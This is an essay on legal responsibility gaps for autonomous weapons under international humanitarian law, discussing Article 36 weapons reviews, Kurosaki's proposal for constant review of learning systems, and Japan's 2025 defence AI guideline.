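In the third version, the testers tried dusk and every other condition they could reasonably think of. The error came from a rare combination of glare and the dye in that tarpaulin. No individual is guilty, and the state may not be responsible either, because the duty to take precautions covers only what is feasible. Some states and lawyers hold that a state is not necessarily responsible for such "true accidents", as Boulanin and colleagues call them. If there was a breach, the state might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance materially impossible.

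If nobody broke a rule, there is no violation for anyone to be responsible for, just as when a guided bomb's fin jams through no one's fault. But whether the accident was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Nobody could have foreseen the specific trouble with the dye, although it was foreseeable that the software would eventually make some strange mistake. Nishino cites a 2021 report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research for the point that every autonomous weapon will show faults in use that testing missed. A state cannot plead *force majeure* if it assumed the risk of the event, and a state that launches such a weapon knowing about these faults has arguably done so. The argument is much weaker against the captain, because knowing that something may go wrong is very different from knowing that civilians will die.

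### How much of the gap remains

"The machine decided" is no defence for a state, or for a person who knew what the machine would do, as opponents of a ban rightly argue. But their claim that fielding an unpredictable system would plainly be a war crime is too strong, because the prosecutor has to prove what the commander knew. A commander who asks few questions about a weapon is therefore safer from prosecution than one who reads every test report. This gives commanders a reason not to learn about their weapons, and makes the fear of prosecution a weaker safeguard than the opponents suggest.

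Most of the remaining gap lies in cases like the missed fault. These will probably be common, because Boulanin and colleagues expect unlawful harm from autonomous weapons to come more often from neglected precautions than from deliberate attacks on civilians. Such cases also occur without autonomous weapons. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military found that its personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but it did not treat the violations as war crimes because it considered them unintentional, and it imposed only administrative and disciplinary measures. Autonomy seems likely to widen this gap by spreading decisions over more people and years. Bo and colleagues note that opaque software also complicates investigations, but that a weapon's digital logs could help investigators trace who did what.

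A requirement of human control would close less of the responsibility gap than its supporters tend to assume. Suppose the rules oblige a sergeant to approve each strike on a screen, and the sergeant approves one after honestly mistaking a covered load for shells in poor light. A human has made the decision, but without criminal intent. If the sergeant merely fails to press the abort button, Bo and colleagues consider it unsettled whether that omission can be a war crime. The philosopher Robert Sparrow warned in 2007 that it would be unfair to blame commanders for machines they cannot control, and the same objection could apply to blaming a sergeant who has three seconds to decide.

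The other merits of human control are mainly that it should lead to fewer mistaken strikes. The sergeant might notice a child on top of the load, and an operator who has to understand the weapon before using it cannot easily claim ignorance of its faults. States that want someone to answer for the mistaken strikes that still happen have more direct remedies. They could make recklessness sufficient for war crimes everywhere, which would cover the captain who knew of a small risk. They could also adopt a form of strict liability, which the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 under the name "war torts". A state would then pay for the harm without proof of fault, even after a freak accident, though no individual would be punished.

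### Responsibility as a group

Looking for one guilty person may be part of the problem, since military decisions usually involve many people, as in the air strike Ekelhof describes. Miller treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility, which individuals share because they acted together. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. The killing is a joint action, so all of them share moral responsibility for it.

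Miller concludes that there is no gap in moral responsibility for autonomous weapons, even if there is a legal one. Leaders who deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that it is unpredictable are morally responsible for the bad results, and designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. This view fits the case of the missed fault well, since the testers, the officials who accepted their work and perhaps the colonel are each partly to blame for the family's deaths, although none of them is a war criminal. It fits the freak accident only if knowing in general that such weapons are unpredictable is enough for blame, which is harder to accept when the testing was thorough.

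Blame can also be shared among so many people that nobody feels responsible, and a criminal court still has to establish the guilt of each defendant. More practically, Miller suggests assigning responsibilities to particular military roles in advance, so that institutions can hold people to account for failing to meet them. An army could, for instance, make a named officer responsible for testing the weapon in poor light. If that officer skipped the tests, a disciplinary board could punish the omission without having to show that anyone meant to kill the family on the road. Miller also thinks there may be grounds for holding the institution or unit itself liable under regulatory or criminal law.

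## Weapons reviews before and after deployment

Kurosaki's main practical proposal is preventive. He wants states to check whether an autonomous weapon can operate lawfully, both during its development and after its deployment. Existing treaty law clearly requires only the check during development.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the more than 170 states that are parties to the Protocol to review any new weapon or way of fighting that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. A government must review a drone whether it builds the drone itself or buys it abroad, and it may not put off the review until a war begins.

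The reviewer must determine whether using the weapon would break the Protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, "in some or all circumstances". States have ratified different treaties, so two states can properly reach different answers about the same weapon. A reviewer normally begins by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright and whether the weapon is by nature indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering. Most autonomous weapons would probably pass those tests. It is harder to determine where and how using them would be unlawful. A munition that seeks out tanks may be acceptable in a desert but not in a suburb, so a useful review attaches conditions to its approval on where and how the weapon may be used.

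Article 36 sets no procedure for these reviews. The ICRC reads it as implying a duty to set up internal procedures, and holds that other parties can ask to be informed about those procedures. But no state has to publish a review, and no international body is responsible for examining one.

It is less clear whether states outside the Protocol have the same duty. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons*, an older article put online by its publisher in 2017, treats Article 36 as restating the customary duty to carry out obligations in good faith, which would bind all states. The ICRC also derives the duty to review from the general obligation to ensure respect for IHL. Buchan (2026) returns to the question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons.

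### Why Kurosaki wants the review to continue

Kurosaki calls the duty groundbreaking because it brings weapons research under international law in peacetime. But he also stresses that the text does not require a state to review a weapon again once its forces have it.

That limit matters more for software that learns. To improve a weapon's compliance with the law through machine learning, developers have to repeatedly collect data on how the whole system behaved in the field, analyse it and correct the system. They also have to deal with bias in the data, weak security in the communication links and attacks on the sensors. Kurosaki thinks it would not be easy to derive such a broad and continuous review from a duty to check in advance. He therefore calls for a framework of 不断の審査 (*fudan no shinsa*, "constant review") to supplement Article 36. Lawyers would build this framework by interpreting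 other provisions of the Protocol and by developing customary law. He does not say how often a state should repeat the review or what should happen to a weapon that fails it.

### A model that changes after it passes

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition whose software recognises mobile rocket launchers. Testers run the software on thousands of images, including 1,000 of combine harvesters, which are also large and boxy and stand in fields. The software misclassifies two of these as launchers. The legal reviewer approves the munition for use in open country but not in towns.

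Three months into a war, engineers retrain the model on footage from the front, which shows many launchers but hardly any harvesters because the farmers have fled. The new version finds launchers under camouflage nets that the old one missed, but it now mistakes one harvester in ten for a launcher. This puts the farmers at risk when the front moves and they return for the harvest.

The review before adoption would have caught a model that confused the two vehicles from the start, or a test programme that had left out farm machinery. It could not examine later versions of the software, but it could have made approval conditional on new tests after any change.

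Retesting the new version helps only if the engineers check its errors on harvesters. If harvesters make up one per cent of the test images, the new fault lowers overall accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the improvement on launchers could easily hide it. A continuing review would test every version on the same civilian vehicles and report the errors for each type separately. It would also collect recordings of strikes, so that after the munition hits one harvester, the army can find out whether it is likely to hit others.

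The engineers must then send the results to the legal reviewer, who decides whether the original approval still holds and whether to bring back the old version. A commander who hears about the burnt harvester should stop using the munition near farms without waiting for the reviewer, because Article 57 requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack when the target turns out to be civilian. Article 82 requires the state to make legal advisers available to the commander. If the state has no system for passing on these reports, the munition will keep hitting harvesters even if each person acts sensibly.

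Article 36 probably covers more of this case than Kurosaki allows. The retrained version is separate software that the army develops and then adopts, so it is reasonable to call it a new means of warfare and require a review before its release. His doubt is more convincing for a munition that updates itself every day, since there is no obvious moment of adoption. It also applies when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. If the returning farmers drove a model of harvester that the original testers had never seen, the munition would become more dangerous even though the army had adopted nothing new. Armies can also invalidate a reviewer's assumptions by using a weapon in new places or against new targets, a trend that the ICRC (2026) warns is already under way.

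In a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, the United Kingdom said that human control comes from "the cumulative effect of multiple safeguards" over a weapon's development and use. On that view, the lawyer in the example who keeps the munition out of towns exercises some control over strikes months later. That seems right, but the lawyer has not made a decision about any particular vehicle, so the ICRC's demand that a person determine the legality of each attack would still need a separate answer.

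### Constant care as a basis for review

Kurosaki's phrase for constant review takes its adjective from 不断の注意 (*fudan no chūi*), the Japanese for "constant care" in Article 57. In a note to the same passage, he cites his 2020 chapter on weapon autonomy and the duty of constant care. That duty is evidently one of the provisions he has in mind, although he does not develop the connection in the 2022 article.

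Two other lawyers, Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, set out much of the reasoning in *Machine Autonomy and the Constant Care Obligation* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog. Most of Article 57 concerns attacks, but its first paragraph concerns "military operations", which, according to the ICRC's commentary, include any activity that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". Jenks and Liivoja conclude that the paragraph imposes a separate, broader duty. They cite a study group of the International Law Association, which described this duty as a positive and continuous obligation to reduce risk and prevent harm through due diligence.

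Jenks and Liivoja apply this to driverless supply vehicles, not to weapons reviews, but the argument also applies to reviews. Retraining a target-recognition model for use at the front is an activity with a view to combat. An army that knows retraining can introduce new errors would fail to show due diligence if it released the new version untested.

Some read the paragraph more narrowly. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) has a table of legal duties that lists constant care under precautions in attack. A reader who commented on the blog post doubted whether constant care adds an obligation beyond distinction. Jenks and Liivoja's broader reading fits the text better, since the drafters used "military operations" in one paragraph and "attack" in the next. Even so, due diligence is a loose standard that a few hours of testing by competent engineers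 might satisfy, with no lawyer involved.

The duty of constant care can also be a reason for more autonomy. Jenks and Liivoja suggest that if driverless vehicles became safer for civilians than remotely piloted ones, a state that owned them might have to use them. Similarly, if the retrained munition made fewer mistakes overall, an officer could cite the duty as a reason to keep it.

Another difficulty is that the duty applies only to operations in an armed conflict, so it cannot govern a weapon receiving software updates in a depot in a country at peace. Japan has not fought a war since 1945, so its current forces have existed only in peacetime. The ICRC's argument from the obligation to ensure respect for IHL is more useful in peacetime, because that obligation applies then too.

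### The 2022 proposal and the ministry's guideline

Kurosaki took the idea of reviewing "the entire life cycle" from the March 2022 proposal by Japan, the United States and four other states. Their paper, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), asks states to consider its principles when they design, develop, deploy and use these weapons. It recommends testing in realistic conditions, training for operators, reports and investigations of possible violations, and limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of use. A legal reviewer should understand the weapon's limitations and planned uses, and should advise on practical measures to help its users obey the law.

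The paper requires repeated review in fewer cases than its language about life cycles suggests. Under it, states must review new weapons and any modification that "significantly changes the use" of an existing one. The retrained munition is still used to destroy rocket launchers, and only its errors are different, so a government could read the paper as requiring no second review. The six states also left each government free to choose its own method and agreed to apply the principles only "as appropriate".

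The Japanese government's statement of 9 March 2022 presented the proposal as a restructuring of what states had already agreed in Geneva. Several delegations supported it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*. *Growing Consensus on Policy at UN Discussions on AWS* (2022), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports that by June states were expressing scepticism about non-binding principles and calling for binding rules. The life-cycle language nevertheless remained in the Geneva experts' 2023 report, which calls for compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, as the lawyer Arimoto (有本, 2025) notes in *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介*, a survey of international work on military AI.

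In June 2025 Japan's Ministry of Defense issued its own *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*. The defence minister, Gen Nakatani, said at a press conference on 6 June that it was meant to manage risk across the ministry's research and development and to let companies know what to expect if they take part.

The guideline applies mainly to prototypes that use machine learning. If the AI's output does not affect the system's destructive functions, the project is low-risk and the office running it largely does its own assessment. Every other project goes through a legal and policy review before it starts. The reviewers, who include legal experts, ask whether the concept allows for distinction, proportionality and precautions, and whether it leaves room for "an appropriate level of human judgment" within a responsible chain of command. The ministry cancels projects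 that fail. Those that pass are classified as high-risk and undergo technical reviews before they begin and again before design approval, testing and operations. Ministry specialists carry out these reviews and consult outsiders when necessary.

The ministry treats compliance with IHL as a legal requirement, but says the ban on lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement reflects Japan's current policy, which it may revise. Kurosaki's article makes a similar distinction, since his legal test concerns whether the machine can comply with IHL.

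The guideline includes much of what Kurosaki wanted before deployment. Reviewers assess the same weapon several times and look for features that will matter later, such as a way for operators to improve the system when they notice a malfunction. An appendix suggests software that detects when the data a model receives in use have drifted from its training data, which might have given warning when the harvesters came back. The ministry also recommends that units try out prototypes and send back results for further improvement. But the guideline covers only the period from concept to the end of research and development, after which the units manage the risk. It does not require a new legal review when somebody retrains a fielded model. Kurosaki's advisory work for the ministry is not evidence that he contributed to the text.

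The two risk classes also fit badly with constant care. A driverless supply truck, which is close to the example Jenks and Liivoja chose, would normally count as low-risk because its AI steers and does not shoot, yet it could run over civilians. The ministry also left a gap for projects already under way, saying only that it would consider individual responses. Its English summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), lists an unmanned combat support vessel begun in fiscal 2024 and AI for unmanned aircraft begun in fiscal 2022, so at least two of the ministry's main projects fall into that group.

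The instrument closest to Kurosaki's constant review is a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. According to the Japanese guideline, 58 states had endorsed it by December 2024. They pledge to test military AI throughout its life cycle and, where a system keeps learning or updating, to make sure through monitoring or similar means that critical safety features have not degraded. This pledge would cover the harvesters, but the declaration is not legally binding.

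### Chips, patents and trade law

Kurosaki adds that a state can build weapons reliable enough to pass such reviews, and keep them reliable, only if it has advanced technology and a steady supply of semiconductors and other materials. He therefore connects compliance with IHL to Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of May 2022, which supports supply chains for critical goods, protects infrastructure, funds joint public and private research, and keeps some patent applications secret. These measures can restrict academic and commercial freedom, and subsidies for domestic production may conflict with World Trade Organization rules. Those rules contain exceptions for essential security interests, which a WTO panel first interpreted in 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on goods in transit. The connection between supply chains and compliance is real but loose. An army that cannot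 get processors may be unable to retrain a faulty model, but a state that lacks the chips for a reliable autonomous weapon can still obey the law by not using an unreliable one, and a government with good chips can still fail to test its weapons honestly.

### Can reviews bear this much weight?

Kurosaki expects weapons reviews to become more important as states compete over military AI. But in 2017 SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported that only "a very limited number of states" were known to have a formal review mechanism. Others may have kept theirs secret, and governments have taken more interest since then. In March 2025 Australia convened its third expert meeting on reviewing autonomous weapons, where government experts described their national practice. Sharing practice is voluntary, however, and a new customary duty of constant review would need many more states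 to carry out such reviews and to regard them as legally required.

States also review their own weapons. The ministry or army that wants the weapon usually employs the reviewer, and outsiders seldom see the result. Kurosaki writes of transparent research and use but does not propose publishing reviews or opening them to inspection. In Boyd, Conn and Trabucco (2025), *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry*, Lena Trabucco concludes from the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which colonial powers evaded, that a legal rule needs credible verification. The later ban on chemical weapons worked better partly because it came with an international inspectorate. Inspecting software would be much harder because a state could change it after the inspectors left. Governments could at least publish their procedures and the number of weapons they had rejected or restricted, without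 revealing how any weapon works.

The technical objection is probably the most serious. Bradley Boyd, a former US Army officer, explains in the same collection that AI models become less reliable as their inputs depart from the training data, and that war produces many such inputs. Testers would also need about 3,000 independent trials without a single error to be 95 per cent confident that a munition misidentifies fewer than one harvester in 1,000. They would need similar numbers for buses and ambulances, and further trials for dusk or snow. Results for the old version do not prove that the retrained one is safe, so in principle testers would have to repeat much of this work after every update.

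An army could respond by freezing the model and releasing only two or three tested versions a year. It would then adapt slowly when the enemy changed its camouflage, and commanders would press for exceptions. The army could instead confine the munition to places where harvesters, buses and ambulances are very unlikely to appear. The reviewer would then have far fewer conditions to test, but the weapon would be less useful.
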